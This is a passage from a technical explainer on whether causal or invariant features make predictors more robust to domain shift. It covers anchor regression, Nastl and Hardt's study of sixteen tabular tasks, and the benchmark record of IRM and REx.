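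The direction of a shift matters too. In another example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shift the hidden confounder instead of X, and the causal coefficient has a larger error than ordinary regression at every size of shift. For the diabetes task, a comparable shift would be moving to a state with an older population when age is missing from the data. Anchor regression with γ = 5 still predicts well in this example, but its guarantee covers only directions in which the training domains varied.

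Later work extends anchor regression. Jakobsen and Peters prove a similar guarantee for K-class estimators, a family that econometricians have used since the 1950s. They also introduce PULSE, which uses the data to choose the tuning parameter. It picks the solution closest to ordinary regression for which a statistical test finds no correlation between the anchor and the prediction errors. PULSE estimates the causal coefficient, and in simulations its estimates varied less from sample to sample than standard instrumental-variable estimates. *Causality-oriented robustness* introduces DRIG, which includes anchor regression as a special case and protects against a wider variety of shifts. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) deals with bounded shifts when the training data do not fully determine which shifts to guard against. Researchers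 have also applied anchor regression to intensive-care data.

### Can invariance win on average?

A worst-case guarantee is a weak reason to choose a model for use in many ordinary settings. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore add a result about average performance, their Proposition 2. It assumes a set S of causes, an outcome Y = α·S + ε, and one effect, Z = gY + noise, with all variables Gaussian. Only the slope g differs between domains. The slope for each training or test domain is drawn independently from the same distribution, which has mean zero.

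Under these assumptions, the invariant predictor based on S has an average error over new domains no larger than that of regression on the pooled data with all features, however little the slopes vary. Its error is also the same in every domain. In simulations with two training domains, the pooled model's error became larger on average and more variable as the slopes became more diverse.

Much depends on the slopes having a mean of zero, which implies that Z rises with Y in some domains and falls with Y in others, with no overall tendency. Any link that the pooled regression finds is then due to chance, because the training data cover only a few domains. Suppose there is one cause, all the noise terms have variance 1, and the two training domains have slopes of 0 and 1. The regression gives Z a coefficient of 0.29. If the slopes in new domains have variance 1, its average error there is 1.27,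 compared with 1 for the invariant predictor. With hundreds of training domains, the positive and negative slopes would cancel, the coefficient would shrink to almost nothing, and the two predictors would have nearly the same average error.

Few real effects behave like this. Diabetes presumably raises the risk of high blood pressure everywhere, though by different amounts. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that when the mean slope is not zero, the invariant predictor predicts better on average only if the slopes in new domains vary enough. The threshold depends on the mean and on the slopes in the training domains.

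If there are many training domains, drawn in the same way as the new ones, the invariant predictor cannot have noticeably lower average error than pooled regression. Pooled regression finds the linear predictor with the lowest average error over the training domains, and that average is then nearly the same as the average over new domains. If the slopes in the example have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the pooled model's average error approaches 0.75, still below the invariant predictor's 1. The invariant predictor can therefore do better on average only if there are few training domains or if the new domains differ more than the training domains did.

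Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also tried their method on a real dataset about schools, where it performed about as well as pooling. They suspect the schools were too similar for invariance to matter.

### A few labelled outcomes from the new domain

All of these results assume that the modeller has no outcomes from the new domain, but often a few are available, for example from a hospital's first weeks with a new system. Kostin and colleagues ask how much causal knowledge helps in that situation. The modeller has plenty of data from the old domain, n labelled examples from the new one, and several candidate models, each trained on a different set of features. The modeller uses causal knowledge to list the candidates and the labelled examples to choose among them.

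The key quantity is Δ, the difference between the expected errors of two candidates in the new domain. For linear regression with bounded variables, Kostin and colleagues prove that about 1/Δ labelled examples are enough to do as well as the better candidate, if that candidate is close to the best possible linear predictor. The number of examples must also exceed a minimum that grows with the number of features. With more candidates, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates that remain plausible.

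They also prove that fewer examples are not enough. If n is below some constant times 1/Δ, then for any rule that picks one of the two candidates, there are domains in which it has at least a fixed probability of picking the worse one. With so few examples, even more flexible methods, such as averaging the candidates, have at least a fixed probability in some domains of an error Δ/8 or more above the best achievable. Causal knowledge therefore helps reliably only when the candidates' errors differ by more than roughly 1/n.

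In the example with two causes and two effects, the choice is between the all-features predictor and the stable blanket, and Δ is the distance between t²/9 and 1/6. Ignoring constants, which the theory does not specify, 1/Δ is 6 at t = 0, 18 at t = 1, 150 at t = 1.2, and about 1 at t = 3. The choice hardly matters at t = 1.2, close to the crossing, because the two errors differ by less than 0.01. For linear models with additive shifts, the extra error of non-invariant models almost always grows in proportion to t², so large shifts make the bad candidates easy to identify.

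The selection procedure first discards any candidate that is clearly worse than a regression on the new data alone, which guards against being misled by the old domain. It then repeatedly combines the survivors and drops those whose predictions lie too far from the combination. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled examples is simpler but has a weaker guarantee, under which the required number of examples can grow as 1/Δ² instead of 1/Δ. At t = 1, 1/Δ² is 324 and 1/Δ is 18.

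In simulations of the example, the procedure followed the all-features predictor at small shifts and the stable blanket at large ones, even when the candidates included every possible set of features. At medium shifts, the procedure did worse than the stable blanket when given only four labelled examples, but came much closer when given eight. Kostin and colleagues then tested the procedure on physical and genetic data.

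Labelled outcomes from the new domain also allow other models to beat the invariant one. A regression on the new domain's data alone approaches an error of 1/3 as the data accumulate, which is lower than the stable blanket's 1/2 at any t. Correcting the all-features predictor needs even less data in this example, because the shift only makes its predictions too high by a constant. Estimating that constant from n labelled outcomes and subtracting it gives an expected error of (1/3)(1 + 1/n), which matches the stable blanket at n = 2 and beats it from n = 3 on. This works only because the shift is additive. If the slope between Y and X₃ had changed as well, correcting the model would take more data.

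## What happened when causal features were tested on sixteen real datasets?

The calculations so far used invented equations and shifts of a chosen size. Nastl and Hardt used real data in a study presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. For sixteen prediction tasks, they trained the same kinds of models on different sets of features and measured accuracy in a domain not used for training. The features they classed as causes did not predict measurably better than all the features together on any task, either in the original domain or in the new one. The implications for causal prediction depend on how they chose the causes and how much those features could predict.

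### The tasks

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, the benchmark by Gardner and colleagues. The other two, on health care use and poverty, come from earlier work that Hardt coauthored. The last four columns give the number of features in each set.

| Task and outcome | Training domain → test domain | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anticausal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps: household received them in the past year | Eight US regions → East South Central | 28 | 25 | 12 | – |
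| Income: employed adult earns $56,000 or more | Eight US regions → New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Public coverage: low-income person has public health insurance | No disability → disability | 19 | 16 | 8 | – |
| Unemployment | High school diploma or more → no diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting: person voted for president | Rest of the US → South | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Diabetes diagnosis | White → all other groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
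| Hypertension diagnosis, age 50 and over | Underweight or normal weight → overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| College Scorecard: low degree completion | Some types of college → other types | 118 | 34 | 11 | – |
| ASSISTments: pupil solves an online problem at the first attempt | About 700 schools → 10 other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |
| Long stay in intensive care | Other insurance → Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
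| Death in hospital after admission to intensive care | Other insurance → Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Readmission of a diabetic patient within 30 days | Other admission sources → emergency room | 46 | 42 | 5 | – |
| High blood lead level in a child | Higher family income → low family income | 7 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Sepsis within six hours | Up to 47 hours in intensive care → longer | 40 | 39 | 5 | – |
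| High use of health care | Public insurance → private insurance | 218 | 129 | 20 | – |
| Poverty: household income at least three times the poverty line | US citizens → non-citizens | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |

The sixteen tasks amount to fewer than sixteen independent trials, because the data come from eleven sources and four of the tasks use the same census survey. Each task also has only one test domain. The study can therefore compare accuracy in that domain and the drop in accuracy from training to test, but it cannot measure worst-case error over a class of domains, which the theorem concerns.

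### How Nastl and Hardt sorted the features

Nastl and Hardt labelled a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. Because this strict rule might exclude real causes, they also defined a wider set of "arguably causal" features. This set adds features that may both affect the outcome and be affected by it, and features whose effect on the outcome is plausible but uncertain. They labelled a feature anticausal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue that the feature affects the outcome. Some features fit none of these groups. They based the labels on published research, government sources and advice from an intensive care doctor.

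In the income task, which is to predict whether someone earns $56,000, the strict rule excludes education, occupation and weekly working hours, although all three are in the arguably causal set. The causal set contains age, sex, race and place of birth. Education is excluded because schooling leads to better-paid jobs, but people also need money to pay for college. Occupation and working hours are excluded for similar reasons.

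The features counted as effects of income are buying health insurance directly from an insurer, having Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and looking for work. Marital status and insurance through an employer don't belong to any of the groups.

For deaths in hospital, the strict set is even more limited, with age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight but no vital signs. The doctor helped choose the most important routine measurements for the arguably causal set. Nastl and Hardt regard these as proxies for the patient's health, but the measurements also influence treatment and, through it, the risk of death.

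### Training and comparing the models

For each task and feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model. These included gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost, which add up many small decision trees, and several neural networks designed for tables. Eight tasks had at least two training domains with enough data, which allowed another 11 methods, some of them designed to find invariant relationships. (Those did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.) Every method had 50 trials with different settings, so the main comparison involved

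3 × 8 × 12 × 50 + 3 × 8 × 23 × 50 = 42,000 models.

Another 468,000 or so models served for the additional experiments and robustness checks.

The researchers trained models on 80% of the data from the training domain, used 10% to choose settings, and measured in-domain accuracy on the remaining 10%. They didn't use any data from the test domain for training or choosing settings, just as someone who must deploy a model in a new place before any outcomes from there are available couldn't.

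For each method, they kept the version with the best in-domain validation accuracy, and they added the best result that Gardner and colleagues reported for the task. They then looked for the Pareto frontier of each feature set. A model is on the frontier if no other model with the same features is at least as good on both in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy and better on one of them. They also dropped models that did worse in-domain than a constant predictor. Comparing frontiers avoids deciding how much in-domain accuracy is worth giving up for out-of-domain accuracy.

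Each accuracy has a 95% confidence interval whose width depends on the number of test examples. The voting task has only 8,280 observations, so its in-domain test set has at most 828, and an accuracy of 85% is uncertain by at least 2.4 percentage points either way. The public coverage task has 5.9 million observations, so its intervals are very narrow. For the shift gap, Nastl and Hardt combined the two intervals by taking the square root of the sum of their squared half-widths. These intervals do not cover the uncertainty about which new domain a model might face. For example, a large sample from New England does not show how the same models would do in another region.

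### All features did at least as well on every task

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy in and out of domain, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features did better than causal features on both, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| All features had a significantly smaller accuracy drop than causal features | 7 of 16 |
| All features and arguably causal features had indistinguishable drops | 15 of 16 |
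| Causal-feature models essentially predicted the majority label | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anticausal features to the causal sets improved out-of-domain accuracy | 5 of 5 |

"Up to error bars" allows ties, so the first row means that no other feature set was measurably better than using all features on any task, not that using all features had a measurable lead on every task. In the childhood lead task, for example, every feature set had a balanced accuracy close to 50%, which is what a constant predictor scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct predictions among people with the outcome and the share among people without it.

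The paper plots accuracies instead of listing them, so the next table gives approximate ranges from the plots for five tasks. Each range runs roughly from the accuracy of the constant predictor to the best accuracy that any feature set achieved.

| Task | Causal features | All features | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 23 | 68–84% | 60–80% |
| Hospital mortality | 5 | 7,491 | 90–96% | 87–89% |
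| Diabetes | 4 | 25 | 87.2–87.8% | 82.5–83.5% |
| Unemployment | 11 | 26 | 96.6–97.4% | 95.0–96.0% |
| Sepsis | 5 | 40 | 98.7–98.8% | 92.4–92.8% |

A count of 16 out of 16 weights every task equally, although good features help much more on some tasks than on others. For income, they raise out-of-domain accuracy by about 20 points over the constant predictor, compared with about one point for diabetes and less than half a point for sepsis.

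The income task also shows how additional features can reduce the drop. The constant predictor loses 7.7 points when tested on New England, because more people there earn above the threshold. The best models lose only about two or three points, probably partly because jobs and schooling also differ between the regions, and a model that includes them can predict the higher incomes.

Hospital mortality was the only task on which causal features had the better shift gap. The causal-feature models had a smaller drop in accuracy because they predicted survival for almost everyone. The best models were about five points more accurate than the constant predictor in the training domain but only about two points more accurate among Medicare patients, so their accuracy fell further even though it was higher in both domains.

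### Seven tasks on which causes predicted the majority label

On seven of the sixteen tasks, models trained on causal features predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. The shift gap of such a model mostly reflects a change in how common the outcome is, so these seven tasks provide almost no evidence about whether the relationship between the causes and the outcome was stable.

It also doesn't show that the causes were uninformative. A model answers "yes" only when the predicted risk exceeds 50%, so it would answer "no" for both the 5% and the 40% risk groups in the earlier example, even though the difference matters to a doctor. Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusions when they repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, but that measure also depends only on the yes-or-no answers. A model that gives everyone the same answer scores 50%, no matter how well its risk estimates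 separate the two groups. A measure of the estimates themselves, such as the squared error in the theorem, would have been a more sensitive test.

The result still matters for practical decisions, because someone who wanted accurate yes-or-no predictions would have gained nothing from the causal-feature predictor on those seven tasks.

### Causal status or lost information?

A model with five features may predict worse than one with 7,491 because the other 7,486 add information, whatever their causal relation to the outcome. The first version of the study, *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains* (2024), acknowledged that the cautious selection of features often seemed to leave out important signals.

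The arguably causal sets, the main answer to this problem, keep 15 of 23 features for income, including education and occupation, and 17 of 25 for diabetes, including weight and exercise. They do better than the strict sets on every task, up to error bars, so much of the strict sets' disadvantage may come from lost information. But they do not do measurably better than all features on any task, and on 15 of 16 tasks their accuracy drop is indistinguishable from the all-features drop. If the excluded features were a serious source of fragility, removing them should have made the drop smaller.

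This comparison is more informative when the wider set leaves out more features. The wider set omits only one of 40 features for sepsis and one of seven for childhood lead, so a near tie is almost inevitable in those tasks. The comparison is more useful for income, voting, diabetes, health care use and the College Scorecard task, where at least 30% of the features are neither causal nor arguably causal.

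Both sets, however, differ from the one in the theorem. The strict set can omit direct causes. The wider set is meant to include all the direct causes available in the data, but it also includes features that the outcome may affect, such as body weight in the diabetes task. Nastl and Hardt describe both sets as approximations of the causal parents and note that hidden confounders may affect them.

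A more direct way to separate the effect of causal status from that of the amount of information would be to compare the four causes of income with many random sets of four features and see which lose less accuracy in New England. Nastl and Hardt drew random subsets, but they used them to look for one that did better than the full set.

### 500 random subsets

For each of fourteen tasks, the researchers drew 500 random subsets of the features. On each subset, they trained the four kinds of model with the best average out-of-domain accuracy, running 10 trials per kind instead of 50. This produced 280,000 models, more than half of all those in the study. Except on ASSISTments, no subset gave significantly higher accuracy than the full set of features.

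The two intensive-care tasks with 7,491 features had no such test, because 500 subsets would be a negligible fraction of the 2⁷⁴⁹¹ possible ones. The causal and full feature sets also differ most in size in these two tasks.

How much the test rules out depends on how many subsets are better than the full set. If 1% of subsets are better and every subset is equally likely to be drawn, the chance of missing them all in 500 draws is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. The test is therefore good at finding a single harmful feature, since half of all subsets leave it out. It can also find a small harmful group. In the diabetes task, about one subset in 64 contains none of the six anticausal features, so a sample of 500 would include about eight such subsets.

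But the test would almost certainly miss one particular good combination. Income has 23 features and so about 8.4 million subsets. Only one of these is the set of true causal parents, if the data include them, and the chance that 500 random draws contain it is about 1 in 17,000. The random subsets are therefore good evidence that, except in ASSISTments, no single feature in the full set ruins predictions in the new domain, but weak evidence that no carefully chosen subset would do better.

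### Adding effects of the outcome

According to causal theory, anticausal features should be the riskiest to include. Five tasks have such features: income, unemployment, diabetes, hypertension and poverty. Nastl and Hardt trained models on these features alone and in combination with causal features.

On their own, the anticausal features were not significantly better than a constant predictor in the training domain on any of the five tasks, and on two tasks they did extremely poorly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy on all five. Nastl and Hardt call this astounding. The first version of the paper described the improvement as significant, but the published version drops that word.

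The 50% threshold can explain how features that seem useless alone become useful in combination. Suppose 10% of people have a disease. One of its causes is four times as common among people with the disease as among others, and one of its symptoms is three times as common. Suppose also that the two are independent among sick people and among healthy people. Then:

- with the cause alone, the risk is 31%;
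- with the symptom alone, it is 25%;
- with both, it is 57%.

A model with only one of these features predicts "no" for everyone, so it is as accurate as the constant predictor. A model with both can identify a group for whom "yes" is the better prediction. This also works in the new domain if the symptom remains reasonably informative there.

The result also fits the earlier calculation for linear models, in which including an effect of the outcome improves predictions unless that effect's own mechanism shifts by more than a certain amount. Nastl and Hardt studied the same question in simulations, with data from a graph containing causes and effects of the outcome, features related to it only through a confounder, and other confounders. The equations were either linear with random weights or random neural networks. They trained models on 1,000 examples and tested them on another 1,000 after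 shifting one part of the graph by 0 to 10 units, where the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

Models using all features had the best out-of-domain accuracy in these simulations, except when only the anticausal features shifted and the shift was strong. In that case, models using only the causes predicted better. Some large shifts are easier to handle than they sound, because the task was to predict whether the outcome was above zero. If a shift pushes nearly every outcome to the same side of zero, even a poor model can get most answers right.

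### Features that help without being causes or effects

Nastl and Hardt also removed the anticausal and other non-causal features from the full set one at a time. For features that are neither causes nor effects, they list the cases in which removal significantly reduced out-of-domain accuracy and suggest reasons:

- **Income:** marital status, employer insurance, Medicare, survey year and a person's relationship to the head of the household. Employer insurance, for example, is a clue to somebody's economic position.
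- **Food stamps:** relationship to the head of the household, which distinguishes a family of several generations from a group of roommates.
- **Public coverage:** state and survey year, both of which are clues to economic conditions.
- **Voting:** party preferences and opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control. These may identify groups in which people feel more or less of a duty to vote, and similar groups may exist in every region.
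- **Hypertension:** state of residence, as a clue to socioeconomic status.
- **Sepsis:** the hospital, since hospitals serve populations with different risks.

Most of these features look like proxies for something the dataset doesn't measure, and the relationship apparently held well enough in the new domain to be useful. These explanations are guesses made after seeing the results, as the paper's cautious wording suggests. Still, removing the features showed that the full set's advantage does not come only from uncertain causes that the strict rule excluded. In the sepsis task, removing the hospital, the only feature outside the arguably causal set, made predictions in the new domain worse.

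### Mislabelled features and the ASSISTments exception

Nastl and Hardt expected that they had misclassified some features, so they tested how much one mistake could matter. They removed each causal feature in turn and retrained the models, in case one did not belong in the causal set. They also added each of the other features in turn to the arguably causal set, in case it lacked a real cause. To limit computation, they ran this second test only on tasks with fewer than 50 features to add. The two tests involved 192 altered feature sets and about 170,000 models.

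Except on ASSISTments, no reduced causal set was more accurate than all features in the new domain. Adding a feature to the arguably causal set left out-of-domain accuracy similar or improved it. The conclusions therefore do not depend on how any single feature was classified. The tests are less reassuring about several misclassifications at once, which could easily happen on a task such as voting, with 54 features and few settled facts about what causes what.

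ASSISTments is an online learning tool, and the task is to predict whether a pupil will solve a problem correctly at the first attempt. One feature records the skill being tested, such as rounding. It is about as clear a cause as the study contains, since some skills are harder than others and a pupil's answer cannot change which skill the problem tests. Yet removing this feature greatly improved accuracy in the new schools. In the plots, the full feature set reaches about 60% accuracy there, while some subsets without the skill feature reach roughly 80%. Every random subset that did better than the full set lacked this feature.

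Nastl and Hardt report that the distribution of skills differs strongly between the training schools and the test schools, so the models may have had too few examples of the skills common in the new schools. This could explain at most part of the result, because they report in the first version of the paper that removing the feature also greatly increased accuracy in the training domain. A feature with many categories can make a model harder to train or more likely to overfit, even without a change of schools. Nastl and Hardt call the result an oddity and invite others to explain it.

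The exception offers little support to either side. Training on every available feature was clearly a mistake there, so "use everything" is not a safe rule. But the harmful feature was a cause, so a model restricted to causes would have kept it.

### What Nastl and Hardt conclude

Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem and conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold for data like these. The experiment does not show which assumption failed on which task. Machlanski and colleagues also read the results as evidence that the assumptions fail, but they see a weakness in the design because Nastl and Hardt did not check whether each feature had a stable relationship with the outcome before putting it in a causal set.

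For datasets of this kind, Nastl and Hardt advise training the best possible model on all available features. They limit this advice to prediction in new domains and warn that it should not discourage careful causal inference, for instance about a policy's effects. A model that predicts income well from Medicaid enrolment does not show how expanding Medicaid would affect incomes.

They also offer a possible theoretical explanation for why models that use all features do well. Suppose that the domains are positive reweightings of one another, so that the same kinds of cases occur in every domain but in different proportions. Then the most accurate classifier in one domain is also the most accurate in the others, and a model that is nearly as accurate in its training domain should do well elsewhere. This holds in general only if the weights depend on the features alone. If they also depend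 on the outcome, people with the same features can have different risks in different domains, and the best classifier may differ too.

With that condition, the explanation amounts to covariate shift for the full set of features, which makes the full set invariant. Since the full set contains at least as much information as any of its subsets, no subset can support a better predictor, given enough data. Leaving out effects and proxies therefore doesn't make the predictor more stable under this kind of shift, and may lose information.

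## Do training methods that seek invariance do any better?

Nastl and Hardt chose their causal features by hand, but invariance methods leave the choice to the training procedure. They use data from several labelled domains and penalize a model whose fit differs between them, in the hope that it will learn the stable relationship between the outcome and its causes. Anchor regression does something similar for linear models. The newer methods can also be used when there are no meaningful features to select. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model trained on photos of cows in green pastures, which may learn to recognize grass, a problem that selecting pixels can't fix.

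### What IRM and REx minimize

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits a model into a representation Φ, which transforms the inputs, and a final predictor w that works on the result. Write Rₑ for the average error in training domain e. IRM looks for the Φ and w that

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best final predictor for Φ in every training domain.

This problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation in which Φ is the whole model and w is a single number that multiplies its predictions:

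minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

If scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in some domain, the slope of that domain's error with respect to the scale is not zero, and training adds a penalty to the loss. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

Risk extrapolation (REx), which David Krueger and others proposed in 2020, compares the errors themselves. It minimizes

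Σₑ Rₑ + β·(variance of Rₑ across the training domains).

According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), as β grows, this approaches the predictor with the lowest error among those whose error is the same in every training domain, if any such predictors exist.

An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how the two methods can differ. A cause X₁ has variance σ². The outcome Y equals X₁ plus noise with variance σ², and X₂, an effect of Y, equals Y plus noise with variance 1. The two training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The last column of the table covers a new domain where σ² = 10 and something raises X₂ by 10 units.

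| Predictor | Error, σ² = 10 | Error, σ² = 20 | Error, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression, 0.06X₁ + 0.94X₂ | 0.92 | 0.96 | 88.8 |
| Cause only, X₁ | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Effect only, X₂ | 1 | 1 | 101 |

The IRM penalty is zero for only two linear predictors here, X₁ and the useless one that always predicts zero. With a large enough λ, IRM therefore comes close to the causal coefficients. With a large β, REx instead leads to a model that relies only on the effect, X₂, because X₂ is the only linear predictor with equal errors in both training domains.

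REx fails here because the noise in the outcome differs between the domains. IRM requires only that the average outcome given the representation stay the same. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that REx and similar methods assume a stronger condition, that the whole distribution of the outcome given the representation stays the same. If the noise in Y were the same across domains and the noise in X₂ varied instead, both IRM and REx would find the cause.

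Both methods seek invariance rather than causation. A variable caused by the outcome meets either method's criterion if it has the same relationship to the outcome in every training domain, so the target is closer to the stable blanket than to the causal-parent predictor. In the model that Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse, the outcome causes the invariant features, although they note that the data would look the same if the features caused the outcome.

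### How many training domains are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that an invariant predictor found in training stays invariant in new domains. The theorem assumes linear models and sufficiently diverse training domains, according to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021). Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate how many training domains are needed in a simple classification problem. Some features have the same relationship to the label in every domain, while d others have a relationship that changes between domains. The model's input is a mixture of both kinds, and it trains on unlimited data from each of E domains.

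When the inputs are a linear mixture of stable and unstable features, invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the best invariant predictor exactly if the number of training environments, E, is greater than the number of unstable feature dimensions, d. If E is d or less, IRM uses unstable features, and some predictor built entirely from them has a lower training error than the best invariant one.

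An invented example shows why. Suppose test A is 2 units higher in sick patients than in healthy ones at one hospital, and 1 unit higher at a second. For test B, the differences are 1 and 2. Neither test is stable, but their sum is 3 units higher at both hospitals, so it looks invariant if the tests are equally noisy. At a third hospital, where the differences are 0 and 1, the sum is only 1 unit higher. In general, making a weighted combination of d features behave the same way in E domains means satisfying E equations with d weights, which is usually possible when E is no larger than d.

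The income task trains on eight US regions, which in this model would be enough for at most seven unstable features. Nobody knows how many of the task's 23 features have an unstable relationship with income.

In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can nearly minimize the IRM objective and give almost the same answers as the invariant predictor on the training data. But in a new domain whose feature averages are far enough from those in training, this predictor gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained model in nearly every case. If the unstable correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. This is possible because the IRM penalty depends only on a model's behaviour where there are training data, and a flexible model can behave differently elsewhere. The theorem shows that the objective cannot rule out such a predictor, but not that training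 would find one. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to REx and other alternatives.

### The benchmark record

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four authors, ran an early large test using DomainBed, a set of image benchmarks they released in 2020 for comparing methods under realistic conditions. According to Nastl and Hardt's summary, no method, including IRM and REx, systematically did better than ERM. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cites DomainBed as evidence that model selection and comparable tuning budgets can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

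Gardner and colleagues ran the comparison on tabular data in 2023. They gave each method 100 tuning trials per task and chose settings by accuracy on validation data from the training domains. IRM and REx could run on nine of the fifteen TableShift tasks, and the next table averages the published accuracies over those nine. Group DRO minimizes the error in the worst training domain.

| Method | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | Shift gap (points) |
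|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 85.3% | 81.8% | −3.5 |
| Plain neural network | 83.5% | 79.5% | −4.0 |
| Group DRO | 83.2% | 79.1% | −4.1 |
| IRM | 80.0% | 74.9% | −5.1 |
| REx | 78.6% | 72.0% | −6.6 |
| Constant predictor | 78.9% | 72.5% | −6.4 |

IRM was no more accurate than the plain network in the new domain on any of the nine tasks, and REx was on average slightly worse than the constant predictor. Neither had a smaller gap than ordinary training. Gardner and colleagues report an average gap of 5.1 points for IRM and 7.1 for the plain network, but the network's average includes a tenth task, ASSISTments, on which its accuracy fell by 35 points. They did not train IRM on that task because it has more than 700 training domains.

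The results for single tasks suggest what went wrong. On diabetes, IRM scored 87.3% in the training domain and 82.6% in the new one, which are exactly the shares of people without diabetes. It also matched the constant predictor on unemployment, and REx did so on diabetes, food stamps, hospital readmission and voting. A model that gives everybody the same answer is a known failure of these methods. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists it as a collapse to features that are invariant but uninformative. (On the two intensive-care tasks, the plain network did hardly better than the constant predictor either, so those tasks reveal little about IRM.)

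Nastl and Hardt tested IRM, REx and three later methods with similar aims (IB-IRM, AND-Mask and CausIRL) on eight of their tasks. None of the five did better on any task than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Their accuracy was mostly between that of ordinary models trained on the causal features and that of ordinary models trained on the arguably causal ones. The difference from one of these two sets of ordinary models was too small to measure on three tasks for IRM, four for REx, two for IB-IRM, and five each for AND-Mask and CausIRL.

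Nastl and Hardt offer two explanations. The methods may have extracted something like the causal features from the data, or they may simply have had little predictive power. The first would be something of an achievement, since the methods would have found without expert help what the researchers had to look up. I think the second is more likely for at least some tasks. Models trained on the causal features often predicted the majority label, and so did IRM and REx in Gardner and colleagues' results. Two models that predict the majority label for nearly everyone will have nearly the same accuracy, whatever they have learned.

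### Has anything changed by 2026?

The pattern still holds for IRM and REx on images. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) compared them with ordinary training on three DomainBed datasets. Each dataset has four domains, such as photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and each domain in turn served as the test domain. All methods used the same fixed, pretrained image network and trained only the layers on top of it. The table gives the average accuracy in the test domains.

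| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.2% | 74.3% | 56.5% |
| IRM | 62.2% | 74.5% | 56.1% |
| REx | 62.0% | 73.6% | 55.9% |
| SaCRL | 64.3% | 78.7% | 59.6% |

Behnam and Wang, who proposed SaCRL, argue that different causal structures call for different kinds of invariance, and that enforcing the wrong kind discards useful information. For example, if the outcome causes the features, then among cases with the same outcome, the representation should have the same distribution in every domain. IRM instead trains the representation to predict the outcome in the same way in every domain. SaCRL measures how badly the data violate each of three invariance conditions and gives the most weight to the condition with the smallest violation.

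SaCRL's gains of 2 to 4 points are the best recent evidence for invariance training, but they are not yet a strong case. In one test, Behnam and Wang trained the whole image network and used photos as the new domain. SaCRL scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. They suggest that the pretrained network was already close to its limit on photos. They also tried a version of the MNIST digits in which colour predicts the label in training, but the relationship is reversed in testing. SaCRL scored 45.2%, ERM 27.2% and IRM 21.3%, all below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible labels.

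For tables, most of the recent work concerns foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables. They take a new task's training data as context and make predictions without further training. Many of them learn from synthetic tables generated by structural causal models, so they might learn to favor causes as predictors. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine on up to three TableShift tasks: loan repayment, voting and childhood lead. They found no inherent advantage in robustness. The models that ranked cases better in the training domain tended to do so in the new one as well. The paper's comparison of models pretrained on real and synthetic tables is hard to use, because it counts TabFM as pretrained on real data but describes its training data as synthetic.

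*Beyond IID* (2026) is a much larger study, with 11 models and 142 datasets. Some of its tasks exclude whole groups, such as a country or a hospital, from training. On these tasks, boosted trees and conventional neural networks still did better than foundation models. Neither study included IRM or REx, so while they show which ordinary models now do best in new domains, they don't show whether an invariance penalty would improve those models.

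### Which data should choose the settings?

Both tabular comparisons of invariance methods used accuracy on validation data from the training domains to choose settings, which puts the methods at a disadvantage. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the causal predictor has an average error of 15 in the training domains, compared with 0.94 for the pooled regression. The IRM objective is lower for the causal predictor than for the pooled regression only when λ is above about 41. Choosing λ by in-domain error would therefore lead to the lowest possible value and the model that uses every correlation.

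This confound could explain a tie between IRM and ordinary training, because in-domain tuning should push the penalty weight λ towards zero. It does not explain IRM's results on TableShift, where its in-domain accuracy was 3.5 points below the plain network's. If tuning had removed the penalty, the two would have been about equal. Perhaps the settings tried did not include a small enough penalty, or the objective was hard to minimize.

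Behnam and Wang removed the disadvantage by choosing the penalty weight based on accuracy in the test domain. This requires outcomes from that domain, and it should make every method with a penalty, including SaCRL, look better than it would in practice. IRM and REx still showed no consistent gain over ERM. The test covered only four weights, from 0.5 to 5, so it doesn't show what a much heavier penalty would do.

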